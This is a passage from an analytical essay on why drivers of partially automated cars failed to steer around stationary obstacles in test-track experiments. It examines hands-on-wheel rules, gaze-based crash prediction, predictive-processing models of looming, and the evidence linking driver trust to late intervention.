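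Earlier experiments do not settle the question either. Pipkorn describes two by Naujoks and colleagues, in which drivers could take their hands off the wheel for up to either 10 or 120 seconds. The longer limit did not make them respond worse to a stationary vehicle that suddenly appeared or, in the second experiment, to a lane drift. However, the drivers got a take-over request first. Most also kept their hands on the wheel even when they did not have to, so the experiments hardly compared holding the wheel with letting go.

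A stricter hands-on-wheel requirement might work better. The test-track drivers only had to touch the wheel while the automation steered. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum force, which would make the driver do part of the steering, but their experiment did not test this.

### Lane drifts and phone use

Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to react to an obstacle. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn, and Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that such a driver might counter-steer by reflex if the car suddenly steered the wrong way. A reflex would not require the driver to decide first whether the car was going to cope. In a cut-out, the car continues ahead, so the driver has no wrong movement to feel.

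There is some evidence that holding the wheel helps drivers respond to lane drifts, but it does not separate this effect from others. Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested 25 drivers in a prototype that sometimes drifted out of its lane unexpectedly. Drivers became much more likely to comply with alerts when ignoring them had consequences. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, one consequence of ignoring reminders to watch the road was having to put their hands on the wheel, and this led to more successful interventions in lane drifts. But the requirement was part of a series of escalating alerts that also made drivers look up, so the improvement could have come from watching the road, holding the wheel or wanting to avoid the next alert.

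Getting drivers to look at the road may produce much of the benefit on its own. *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers' Trust* (Vasquez, 2015) studied 56 drivers on a test track as their car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers who were reminded to pay attention after looking away for seven seconds were five times as likely to react to the drift as those who got no reminders.

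Attention reminders helped a lot in a lane drift, but more than a quarter of the drivers who received them still crashed in the cut-out. One explanation is that a driver who looks up and sees the car crossing a lane marking can tell that something has already gone wrong. A car approaching an obstacle at a steady speed looks the same whether or not it is about to brake. Even when the drift was visible, six of the 16 drivers in Experiment 2 left the car to correct itself.

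The other possible benefit of holding the wheel is that it keeps the hands away from a phone. This seems likely for tasks that need both hands, but less likely for reading a message, which a driver can do with one hand on the wheel. The evidence from the test-track experiments is weak. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who had to hold the wheel looked at the road 96.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A hands-on requirement could still prevent crashes on public roads by reducing phone use, even if it does nothing for drivers who are already looking ahead.

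### Warning signs over the whole drive

Gaze over the whole half-hour drive seems to predict crashes better than gaze in the last few seconds. Tivesten and colleagues used whole-drive gaze data to develop the Automation Expectation Mismatch algorithm, which is meant to identify likely crashers before any conflict occurs. They analysed complete drives by 54 of the test-track drivers and found three warning signs: looking at the road too little, looking at it too constantly, and responding slowly to attention reminders.

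A patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), gives example definitions of all three:

- **Low attention:** The driver looks ahead for less than 30% of a four-second window, or under 1.2 seconds. The system flags a driver who does this more than 3% of the time, both over the last 6 minutes and over the last 30.
- **Concentrated gaze:** The driver looks ahead for more than 92% of a one-minute window, or over 55 seconds. The system flags a driver who does this more than 38% of the time over the same two periods.
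- **Slow response:** The driver takes more than 0.9 seconds on average to do what a reminder asks.

The combined rule flags a driver who shows any of the three. The application reports a sensitivity of 0.952 and a specificity of 0.967, but it calculates specificity as the share of cleared drivers who did not crash, rather than the usual share of non-crashers whom the test clears.

The usual rates can be worked out from the reported figures if the tests used the 54 drivers that Tivesten and colleagues analysed, including all 21 who crashed. For the combined rule:

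- Crashers flagged: 0.952 × 21 = 20
- Drivers classified correctly: 0.907 × 54 = 49
- Non-crashers cleared: 49 − 20 = 29
- Non-crashers flagged: 33 − 29 = 4

The same assumption fits the figures for each separate sign:

| Warning sign | Crashers flagged (of 21) | Others flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Low attention | 12 (57%) | 3 (9%) |
| Slow response | 7 (33%) | 0 (0%) |
| Concentrated gaze | 5 (24%) | 1 (3%) |
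| Any of the three | 20 (95%) | 4 (12%) |

The combined rule therefore had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. Pipkorn and colleagues report that Tivesten and colleagues found low attention in 70% of the drivers who crashed, not 57%, so the published algorithm probably uses somewhat different thresholds.

The three signs mostly appeared in different drivers. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 12 showed low attention, the most common sign, and eight of the other nine showed at least one of the other two signs. The drivers with concentrated gaze fit least well with the idea that a driver whose eyes are on the road is ready to intervene. A system that checked only for looking away would have rated them as excellent supervisors.

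Staring ahead may be a bad sign because it can mean that the driver's mind is busy with something else. Nilsson, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *On-to-off-path gaze shift cancellations lead to gaze concentration*, found that drivers who did a mental task in a simulator concentrated their gaze on the road because they cancelled glances they would otherwise have made elsewhere. The test-track drivers had no such task, but they had half an hour with little to do, and some may have been lost in thought.

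Despite its name, the algorithm measures only drivers' behaviour, not what they expect of the car. Someone who expects the car to handle everything has less reason to watch the road, so low attention could be a symptom of the expectation that leads to the crash. It could also contribute directly, if drivers who rarely look ahead are slower to work out what is happening. Forcing drivers to look at the road more would address this direct effect, but perhaps not the expectation.

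The high hit rate may overstate how well the algorithm would work on new drivers. Tivesten and colleagues developed it on the same drivers whose crashes it then classified, and neither their summary of the results nor the patent application mentions a test on new drivers. The example rule has about ten adjustable numbers, such as window lengths and thresholds, and there were only 21 crashers to fit them to. Rules fitted this closely to a small group usually do worse on other people. Even without this problem, the estimates would be imprecise, with 95% Wilson intervals of 77–99% for the hit rate and 5–27% for the false-alarm rate.

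False alarms would also be a bigger problem on the road, where far fewer drivers are about to crash than the 39% who did in the group of 54. If only 10 of 1,000 drivers would fail to intervene in a conflict, and the algorithm kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would flag nine or ten of those 10 and about 120 of the other 990. Roughly 93% of the drivers it flagged would have intervened anyway.

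How much a false alarm matters depends on how the car responds. Tivesten and colleagues suggest reducing the system's performance or turning it off. The patent application proposes letting the car wander more in its lane, so that the driver sees it is less capable than it seemed. A false alarm would then make the ride less comfortable for a while, which drivers might accept more readily than losing the system.

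## Expecting the car to act

Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the test track said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. An expectation mismatch occurs when the driver expects the car to act in a conflict it will not handle. Victor and colleagues compare this to a ball that falls between two players who each expected the other to catch it.

The patent application *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* describes the mismatch as a gap between what the automation can do and what the driver expects it to be able to do. This description doesn't quite fit the test-track crashes. The drivers in Experiment 3 had seen a video of the system missing an obstacle, so most of them presumably knew this could happen. But people can know that a car misses some objects and still expect it to brake for the one ahead.

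### How waiting uses up the time

A driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to brake has no reason to intervene until the car fails to brake when expected. In Experiment 1, the car began to brake at a time to collision of 2.0 seconds. A driver counting on that would notice nothing wrong until then, and a swerve has to begin about one second before the car reaches the obstacle. That leaves about one second to notice that the car is not slowing down, decide to take over and turn the wheel.

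The drivers in Experiments 2 and 3 had never seen the car stop for a stationary obstacle, so they had to guess when it would brake. Anyone who guessed later than 2.0 seconds had even less time to intervene.

Waiting for the car to steer is worse. The car can start to swerve as late as about one second before the obstacle, which is also the driver's last chance to avoid it. A driver who waits to see whether the car will swerve therefore finds out too late to act. Some drivers seem to have expected the car to steer, perhaps because the lead car had just steered around the obstacle. One driver who crashed in Experiment 2 had almost started to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". In Experiment 1, four of the six drivers who steered said they had wanted the car to follow the lead car into the oncoming lane.

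The display in the test-track car looked the same whether or not the car had detected the obstacle, so drivers had to judge from the car's movement whether it had. For a simulator experiment in *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed a windscreen display that draws boxes around the objects the car has detected.

### What the drivers said afterwards

Gustavsson, Victor and colleagues (2018) analysed the drivers' accounts in *What were they thinking?* According to Pipkorn and colleagues, they found that 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed (95%) had expected the car to act. They also found that 77% had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to intervene.

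The corresponding figure for the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle is less clear. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of them "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car, but they present this as a contrast with the drivers who crashed, so they probably meant "did not expect". If so, about 14 of the 55 expected the car to act and still steered in time. With the 20 who expected it to act and crashed, that makes about 34 drivers, of whom about 59% crashed, compared with only one of the other 42. Expecting the car to act would then have been almost a precondition for crashing.

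In Experiment 3, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One of them explained, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Three of the 16 said they had realised early on that they had to act, so they were probably not just waiting for the car to do so.

Drivers often said they had trusted the car because it had felt safe throughout the drive. One reasoned that it had kept braking for the lead car and had made no mistakes so far. This was a sensible inference from half an hour of experience, but the drive contained no evidence about how the car would respond to stationary obstacles. Two of the five drivers who crashed in Experiment 2 said instead that the technology ought to be able to handle such situations, or else the car was not ready for use. That is an opinion about what carmakers should sell, so watching the car drive might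 not change it.

Other drivers were unsure about their own role. One who crashed in Experiment 2 said that someone who drives such a car and knows it does not avoid bags will take the wheel, but added that "I did not know that I should act on my own". This driver had read a manual that made the driver responsible for safety. The driver's mistake was partly about who was supposed to act, which is different from overestimating the sensors.

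These explanations may not be entirely accurate. Drivers gave them, like the trust ratings, after the cut-out, and Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the outcome may have influenced their answers. It is also more comfortable to tell a researcher at one's own company "I trusted the car" than "I wasn't concentrating". Asking beforehand would have avoided this problem but might have given away the surprise.

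### Acting on what is unexpected

In *Great expectations*, Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018) offer a theory of why people may not respond to a danger they can see. They apply predictive processing, an idea from neuroscience, to driving. On this view, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register, and people respond to errors in these predictions rather than to the sensations themselves.

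A driver can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction or by acting so that it comes true. For example, a driver following another car at a steady distance predicts that the car's image will stay the same size. If the image starts to grow, which researchers call looming, the driver can accept that the gap is closing, brake until the growth stops, or do some of both.

Drivers tolerate looming that they expect, even without automation. Engström and colleagues describe a near-crash in which a driver approached a truck that was about to leave the road. The driver kept going although the truck's image was growing fast, presumably because they expected the truck to be out of the way soon. But another vehicle had blocked the truck's exit, and the truck stopped in the road. The looming became unexpected only when the truck should have been gone but was still there.

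The same reasoning applies to adaptive cruise control. With experience, a driver learns how fast the image of a slower car ahead normally grows (its looming) before the system brakes, and how the braking feels. Looming that fits this pattern gives the driver no reason to intervene, so a driver who predicts automatic braking tolerates more looming than one who does not.

People can be very confident in a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Engström and colleagues cite crashes in Sweden and Finland after two-way cycle lanes became common. Drivers turning right had learned to look left for traffic, and some hit cyclists who came from the right. Similarly, someone who has rarely seen an automated car reach its limits may confidently predict that it will handle a conflict ahead.

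### Looming of the balloon car and the garbage bag

If looming triggers the response, the size of the obstacle might matter. An object of width W at distance D takes up an angle of about W ÷ D in the driver's view. As the car approaches at closing speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about:

W × v ÷ D²

At 58 m and 19.4 m/s, and assuming that the balloon car was 1.8 m wide and the bag 0.6 m:

- Balloon car: 1.8 × 19.4 ÷ 58² = 0.010 radians per second
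- Garbage bag: 0.6 × 19.4 ÷ 58² = 0.0035 radians per second

The balloon car's image grows three times as fast as the bag's. The bag's image doesn't grow at 0.010 radians per second until the driver is 33 m away, 1.7 seconds before reaching it. If drivers steered when the image reached a fixed growth rate like this, they should have steered about a second earlier for the balloon car.

Drivers who met the balloon car showed surprise about two seconds sooner than those who met the bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier. Looming probably had little to do with the early surprise, which typically came before the lead car swerved, when the obstacle was still far away. At 206 m, where the obstacle first came into view, the balloon car's image was growing at only 0.0008 radians per second. But it was half a degree wide, compared with a sixth of a degree for the bag, and a larger object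 is easier to spot.

The steering times make more sense with a different measure of looming, which Engström and colleagues use. They divide the rate of growth by the current size of the image:

(W × v ÷ D²) ÷ (W ÷ D) = v ÷ D

The width cancels out, so the relative growth is one divided by the time to collision, which at 58 m is 0.33 per second for both obstacles. Drivers who respond to relative growth should steer at the same time for a bag as for a car, at least once they have seen the obstacle.

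One result points the other way, since 29 of 30 drivers steered in response to the balloon car but only 25 of 30 did for the bag. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the car's greater looming may have triggered responses that the bag did not, which would require drivers to be sensitive to the absolute rate at which an obstacle's image grows. But a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the type of obstacle had no effect, so it may not need an explanation.

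### A model of the delay

In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) turned the theory into a model of when drivers brake. At each moment, the model multiplies the error, which is the difference between actual and predicted looming, by a constant k, called the gain. Both looming values are measured as closing speed divided by distance. The model adds up the results over time, and the driver brakes when the total reaches 1. The full model also has a random element and a constant for other evidence, which I leave out of the calculations below.

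For a driver who starts with a correct idea of the distance, the total works out as:

k × ln(predicted distance ÷ actual distance)

The researchers chose k = 2.7 to match average braking times from five earlier simulator experiments. With this value, the driver acts when the actual distance falls to 69% of the predicted distance.

We can apply this to the cut-out, starting at 58 m. Suppose that one driver predicts no looming at all, so that the predicted distance stays at 58 m. Two others expect the car to brake at 5.5 m/s², as it did in Experiment 1, but differ in when they expect it to start:

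| Driver's prediction | Predicted distance when the driver acts | Actual distance | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No looming | 58 m | 40 m | 2.1 s |
| Braking from 3.0 s | 31 m | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| Braking from 2.0 s | 17 m | 12 m | 0.6 s |

The first driver has plenty of time to swerve, the second only just enough, and the third too little. All three see the same obstacle and respond to errors in the same way. The third crashes because the car's behaviour matches the prediction until 2.0 seconds before the obstacle, which leaves too little time for the error to build up.

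The exact times mean little, because the calculation applies a model of braking to a swerve. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues also had to adjust their initial settings, which made the simulated drivers brake later than the real ones. On the test track, low-trust drivers typically steered with 1.9 seconds left and high-trust drivers with 1.1. These times are close to the first two rows, but probably by luck, given how many of the numbers in the calculation are borrowed.

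Some drivers who expected the car to act still avoided the obstacle. Under the model, this may also be because they expected it to act sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues propose another reason. Some drivers may have kept predicting how the image of the car ahead would change, as they would when driving themselves, while others may have followed only the general course of the trip, as a passenger might. Drivers in the second group would first have to start making detailed predictions before anything could contradict those predictions, and some may never have started.

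This proposal makes the theory harder to test. In the equation, a driver who predicts no looming responds soonest, whereas in Pipkorn and colleagues' explanation, a driver who makes no prediction about looming responds late or not at all. Nobody measured either of these two states of mind, so the theory can explain both early and late responses after the fact.

### Comparisons with manual driving

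The test-track experiments had no group driving manually, so the evidence on whether automation causes the delay comes mainly from driving simulators. In one simulator study, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared adaptive cruise control, which failed without warning when the lead car braked, with plain cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of the car ahead.

Drivers braked significantly later with adaptive cruise control. Both systems work the accelerator and neither steers. Drivers in both groups could rest their feet and had to move one to the brake, so reaching for the pedal cannot explain the difference. The groups differed in whether they had reason to expect the car to brake.

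In both groups, drivers braked sooner when the lead car braked harder, so those using adaptive cruise control did not just wait a fixed time before braking themselves. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, similarly found that models based on looming matched drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models.

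Adaptive cruise control is supposed to brake for a slowing car, so the drivers in the experiment were right to expect this until the system failed. The experiment therefore does not show that drivers keep expecting the car to act after being told it won't. The test-track drivers had been warned about obstacles in the road.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* comes closer to this situation. The researchers told their 48 participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each participant drove twice with it and twice without. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering response, relative to the moment when the hazard became an actual conflict:

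| Hazard | Manual | Automated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Participants looked at these hazards equally early in both kinds of drive, so the delay arose between looking and acting. They were also more likely to brake or steer in the manual drive when a pedestrian walked up to the road but stopped at the edge. The researchers suggest that drivers may have expected the automation to respond despite the instructions, or that having their hands off the wheel slowed them down.

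I find the first suggestion less convincing here than on the test track. Each participant met 12 hazards or potential hazards with the automation on, and the car responded to none of them. If a mistaken belief about the car caused the delay, the delay should have shrunk as participants learned that the car would not respond. Yet the timing of their responses did not change significantly as the events went on. Participants may have learned little, though, because they usually intervened before they could see what the car would do.

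The instructions may also have encouraged participants to wait. They had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or steering switched it off. If they braked for a pedestrian who then stopped, they had interrupted the task and had to switch the automation back on, whereas a manual driver would have lost almost nothing by slowing down. The researchers also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response. Manual drivers make small steering corrections all the time, so some of their early "responses" may have had nothing to do with the hazard.

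Together with the 15 cruise-control drivers who all avoided the balloon car on the test track, these experiments make it very likely that automation delays intervention. The comparison of the two kinds of cruise control is the best evidence that drivers intervene late partly because they expect the car to brake. None of these experiments shows how much of the delay on the test track came from that expectation.

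### Other explanations

Three other explanations could account for a driver who looks at an obstacle and hits it. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Inattentional blindness | Drivers who crash do not notice the obstacle, and a more noticeable one causes fewer crashes |
| Slow build-up of evidence | Bored or drowsy drivers respond late whatever they expect of the car |
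| Belief that the test is harmless | Drivers notice the obstacle in time and let the car hit it |

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed were paying attention but predicted wrongly. Drivers noticed the balloon car sooner than the bag but hit it just as often, so inattentional blindness alone cannot explain most of the crashes. Many of those who crashed also described thinking about what their own car would do, which they could hardly have done without noticing the obstacle.

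Late noticing may still have affected which drivers crashed, because it adds to any delay from waiting for the car to act. When Pipkorn and colleagues compared high-trust drivers who crashed with those who did not, the driver who crashed showed surprise first in only 31% of pairs. This difference was not significant (p = .028) at the .01 threshold they had set because they ran several tests.

Slow build-up of evidence is harder to rule out. Watching a reliable system is dull, and less alert people may need more evidence before they act. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested this by lowering the gain k in their model and leaving out any expectation of braking. This version fitted the braking times with adaptive cruise control about as well as the expectation model did. The cut-out would not distinguish the two models either. With the lower gain they first tried, 1.1, the driver in the calculations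 above acts 1.2 seconds before the obstacle, almost the same as a driver who expects braking from 3.0 seconds.

The expectation model could predict the average braking times with adaptive cruise control using the settings that the researchers had fitted to plain cruise control, whereas the other model needed a new value for the gain. This makes expectation the simpler explanation, but the researchers point out that both explanations could be true.

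The test-track data also give some support to the expectation explanation. Only two of the 76 drivers in Experiments 2 and 3 reported extreme sleepiness, although milder boredom could have gone unreported. High-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time as low-trust drivers and were slower only to act, whereas general slowness should have delayed both the surprise and the action.

The belief that the test was harmless could explain why two drivers in Experiment 2 chose not to intervene. None of the five drivers who crashed in that experiment touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds. But most of the 16 drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 had begun to steer, although too late, and they would have had no reason to steer if they didn't mind hitting the obstacle.

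The cruise-control drivers are also evidence against this explanation. They had similar grounds for thinking that hitting the soft balloon car would do no harm, yet they all steered around it. The belief may matter more when combined with automation. A driver who thinks the car will probably cope, and that little will happen if it doesn't, may see no harm in waiting. On a public road, drivers would expect a collision to do harm, and some of these drivers might have intervened sooner.

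## What trust explains and what it does not

All 21 drivers who crashed on the test track reported high trust in the car. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that too much trust caused the crashes, and that carmakers should therefore get drivers to trust their cars less. One reason is that "trust" can mean an attitude, a prediction or a way of behaving.

### Trust, reliance, expectation and complacency

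Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a task to the machine. For a driver approaching an obstacle with the automation on, reliance means not steering or braking.

Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, so reliance is poor evidence of trust. The driver who slept through the cut-out in Experiment 1 relied on the car completely, whether or not they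 trusted it.

An expectation is narrower than trust because it is a prediction that the car will do a particular thing at a particular moment, such as brake for a garbage bag in the lane. A driver can trust the car in general without expecting it to respond to the bag.

Complacency means watching less than the task requires because the machine has worked well so far, but researchers use the word loosely. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), which draws on interviews with users of Tesla's systems, lists two drivers under complacency. One "was just not paying attention". The other forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, but may have been watching the road the whole time.

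| Term | What it is | How researchers measured it on the test track |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Attitude | Rating from 1 to 7 after the cut-out |
| Expectation | Prediction | Interview after the cut-out |
| Reliance | Behaviour | Whether and when the driver intervened |
| Complacency | Too little monitoring | Glances away from the road |

A general tendency to trust machines does not necessarily make people complacent. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that measured people's potential for complacency with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but present this as an idea to test.

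### Overtrust in drivers who steered in time

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, which is relying on a machine beyond its capabilities. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

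A harder case is a driver who rates their trust in the car at six out of seven but still steers around the obstacle in time. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided a crash. These drivers overtrusted the car, because their ratings concerned a conflict it could not handle, but they did not misuse it, because they stopped relying on it when they had to.

People can have good reasons to intervene in a car they trust. Suppose that a driver thinks the car will cope with probability p, that taking over has a small cost c, and that a crash has a large cost C. If taking over would prevent the crash, it is the better choice whenever:

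(1 − p) × C > c, or p < 1 − c ÷ C

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as taking over, the driver should intervene unless they are more than 99.9% sure the car will avoid it. If the obstacle is a soft bag on a test track, and hitting it seems only five times as bad as taking over, being 80% sure justifies waiting. A driver who is 95% sure should therefore steer in the first case and wait in the second. Drivers don't do this arithmetic in three seconds, but it shows that even high trust justifies waiting only if a crash would not matter much. The same trust might therefore lead to fewer crashes on a public road than on the test track.

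Timing may also separate the 25 drivers who avoided the obstacle from the 21 who crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues found that high-trust drivers who avoided it took the wheel and steered at about the same time as low-trust drivers. Some of these high-trust drivers may also have noticed the obstacle sooner, which would have let them wait for the car to act and still have time to swerve.

Some of the 25 may have trusted themselves as well as the car. An article on an LSE blog describes users of Tesla's Autopilot who knew that the system had faults. One group had learned how it might behave in different situations and had planned how they would respond. These drivers felt in control, and their trust stayed the same or grew. If some of the test-track drivers were like this, a high rating might have meant "I was confident that we would get past this" rather than "I was confident that the car would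 brake".

### Ratings and reaction times

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the drivers who crashed gave an average trust rating of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so nearly all of them were close to the top of the scale. The other drivers' ratings averaged 3.84 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.09.

Almost none of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had a level of trust near the group's average of 3.84, because they were split roughly evenly between high and low trust.

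High- and low-trust drivers differed in when they acted, but not in when they first looked surprised:

| Median time before the obstacle | High trust | Low trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s | .51 |
| Hands on wheel | 1.23 s | 2.40 s | .001 |
| Steering | 1.10 s | 1.91 s | < .001 |

The second row covers only drivers who were not already holding the wheel. The steering times differ by 0.81 seconds, during which the car travels 16 m. The test statistic is 239 out of 46 × 26 = 1,196 pairs, which means that the low-trust driver steered first in about 80% of pairs.

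Low-trust drivers typically took the wheel at about the moment the obstacle became fully visible, roughly half a second before they steered. High-trust drivers took it more than a second later, at almost the same time as they steered. The times for taking the wheel and for steering come from different sets of drivers, so the gaps between them are only rough. Still, it looks as if low-trust drivers got ready in case they had to act, while high-trust drivers reached for the wheel only once they had decided to steer.

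The high-trust drivers who avoided the obstacle steered only slightly later than the low-trust drivers, so most of the 0.8-second gap in steering times comes from the 21 who crashed. High trust did not slow everyone down by that amount. The high-trust group's median is also later because it includes ten drivers who never steered, whose steering time Pipkorn and colleagues recorded as zero. The low-trust group had no such drivers. To the extent that the gap comes from the crashes, the late steering is not separate evidence about trust.

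### The argument that trust caused the crashes

The case against high trust runs as follows:

1. High-trust drivers steered later than low-trust drivers, and only high-trust drivers crashed.
2. The ratings show how much drivers trusted the car before the conflict.
3. This trust made them wait.
4. Therefore, lowering drivers' trust would prevent crashes.

The difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the drivers' own trust ratings determined which group they were in. People who trust a car highly may also be more relaxed, more willing to take risks or more inclined to believe that nothing bad can happen in a test. Any of these could produce both a high rating and a late response. Removing trust would have prevented all 21 crashes if trust was the whole cause, but none if the ratings only reflect something else about the drivers.

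The ratings may also not match what drivers felt beforehand, because drivers gave them after they had hit or avoided the obstacle. Knowing the outcome could have raised or lowered the ratings. A driver who has just watched the car hit a bag has good reason to trust it less, so the high ratings from drivers who crashed suggest that they were trying to report their earlier feelings. But those drivers may also have overstated their trust to explain the crash, while drivers who grabbed the wheel may have concluded from doing so that they hadn't trusted the car much.

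This kind of hindsight cannot explain all the ratings. If drivers had inferred their trust only from what they did, nearly all of the 55 who steered in time would have reported low trust, but 25 of them reported high trust. Some of those 25 may have kept their opinion of the car because they took over before they could find out that it was not going to brake.

A more serious problem is that the question asked drivers to rate how much they had trusted the car to handle this particular situation, which is close to asking whether they had expected it to act. If a high rating only restates that expectation, trust explains nothing that the expectation doesn't.

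The two answers overlap but are not identical. The interview figures suggest that about 34 drivers had expected the car to act. Since 46 drivers reported high trust, at least 12 of them did not clearly expect the car to act:

| High-trust drivers | Number | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the car to act | At most 34 | 20 (at least 59%) |
| Did not expect it, or were unsure | At least 12 | 1 (at most 8%) |

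High trust seems to have been dangerous mainly when the driver also expected the car to respond to the obstacle. Hindsight could have affected drivers' answers about both trust and expectations, but given this pattern, carmakers have more reason to worry about what drivers expect the car to do in a conflict than about how much they trust it overall.

The best evidence that trust made the drivers wait is that high-trust drivers were slower to act but not slower to show surprise. The delay came between noticing that something was wrong and responding to it, which is when trust in the car would matter.

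However, none of these experiments manipulated drivers' trust, and Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the result is an association. Automation can also delay drivers who have little reason to trust it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation delayed participants who knew that it could not detect any hazards. The delay was about as large as the gap between high- and low-trust drivers on the test track. It does not explain that gap, since both groups were using the automation, but it suggests that some delay would remain even if nobody trusted the car.

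The conclusion would not follow even if trust made drivers wait. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions. A carmaker could lower trust by making the steering less smooth, and drivers might then doubt the steering but still expect the car to brake for a stationary vehicle. Their average trust rating would fall, but they would wait just as long in a cut-out.

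### Studies of trust and intervention

To find out whether trust causes late responses, researchers have to vary drivers' trust. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave one group of drivers information meant to promote trust in an automated car and another group information meant to lower it. The 40 participants then took a 17-minute motorway drive, during which they met a situation where they had to take over to avoid a collision.

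Six participants in the trust-promoted group hit the obstacle, and none in the trust-lowered group did. If each group had 20 members, all six collisions would fall in the same group by chance about 2% of the time. On average, the trust-promoted group also took 1.15 seconds longer to take over, and their smallest time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter.

This is much better evidence of cause than the test-track ratings, because the drivers did not choose which information they got. But the information could have changed what drivers expected the car to do as well as how much they trusted it. The difference in reported trust was only medium-sized. The experiment shows that an introduction can affect collisions, but does not establish whether trust is the reason.

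The study also concerned a Level 3 car. Participants had another task between the situations, and those in the trust-promoted group spent more time looking at it and less time looking at the road or the instruments. They may have responded late because they were looking away. The test-track drivers were nearly all looking at the road in the last two seconds, so trust would have had to affect their responses in some other way.

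In two other situations where taking over was optional, the researchers report that the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the trust-promoted group. This is puzzling, because one would expect people who trust a car more to overrule it less. Unless this is a wording error, the trust-promoting introduction did not simply make drivers more passive.

Two further studies show that leaving the car alone is sometimes the right decision. In *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), 37 people completed drives in a simulated Level 3 car while doing a word-search puzzle. In one drive, the car overtook another vehicle without its turn signals working. In another, a touchscreen message demanded £200 in Bitcoin for the driver's personal data, as if criminals had hacked the car. The car never asked the driver to take over.

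Among drivers with usable recordings, six of 32 took over after the turn signals failed and nine of 33 did so after the ransom message. In both cases, those who did not take over reported higher trust. This is consistent with the idea that trusting drivers intervene less, but the drivers again rated their trust after the event.

The car kept driving correctly, so drivers who left it alone made no mistake. The only crash happened to a driver who had taken over, four seconds after the ransom message appeared. Drivers with high trust were more likely to leave the automation on, as they were on the test track, but here the car could handle the situation. Whether such trust is overtrust depends as much on what the car can do as on the driver's state of mind.

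Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, tested a situation similar to the cut-out, but with a car that responded to the obstacle. After about two hours on public roads, 36 participants went onto a test track in what they believed was a Level 3 car. A hidden cardboard box appeared when the car was about 78 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. The car either braked or swerved gently, at about 0.3 g.

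Only two of the 34 participants with usable video intervened, although about a third reached for the wheel. Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the system enough not to intervene. They infer trust from reliance, but there are other explanations for that reliance. The car began its manoeuvre 3.9 seconds before it would have reached the box, so drivers could see that it was already responding. They also knew that an experimenter in the back seat could take over in an emergency using a second set of controls, and some may have been relying on that person.

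Researchers can also study trust by changing how reliable the automation is. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated car driving through fog. At the end of each of 16 drives, the car approached a crossing and suggested going straight on or braking. Participants had seven seconds to choose by pressing a key. The suggestions were always right for one group of ten, right three quarters of the time for another, and right half the time for the third.

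| Correct suggestions | Trust (1–5) | Self-rated situation awareness (1–5) | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 | 100% |
| 75% | 3.40 | 3.05 | 76% |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.26 | 52% |

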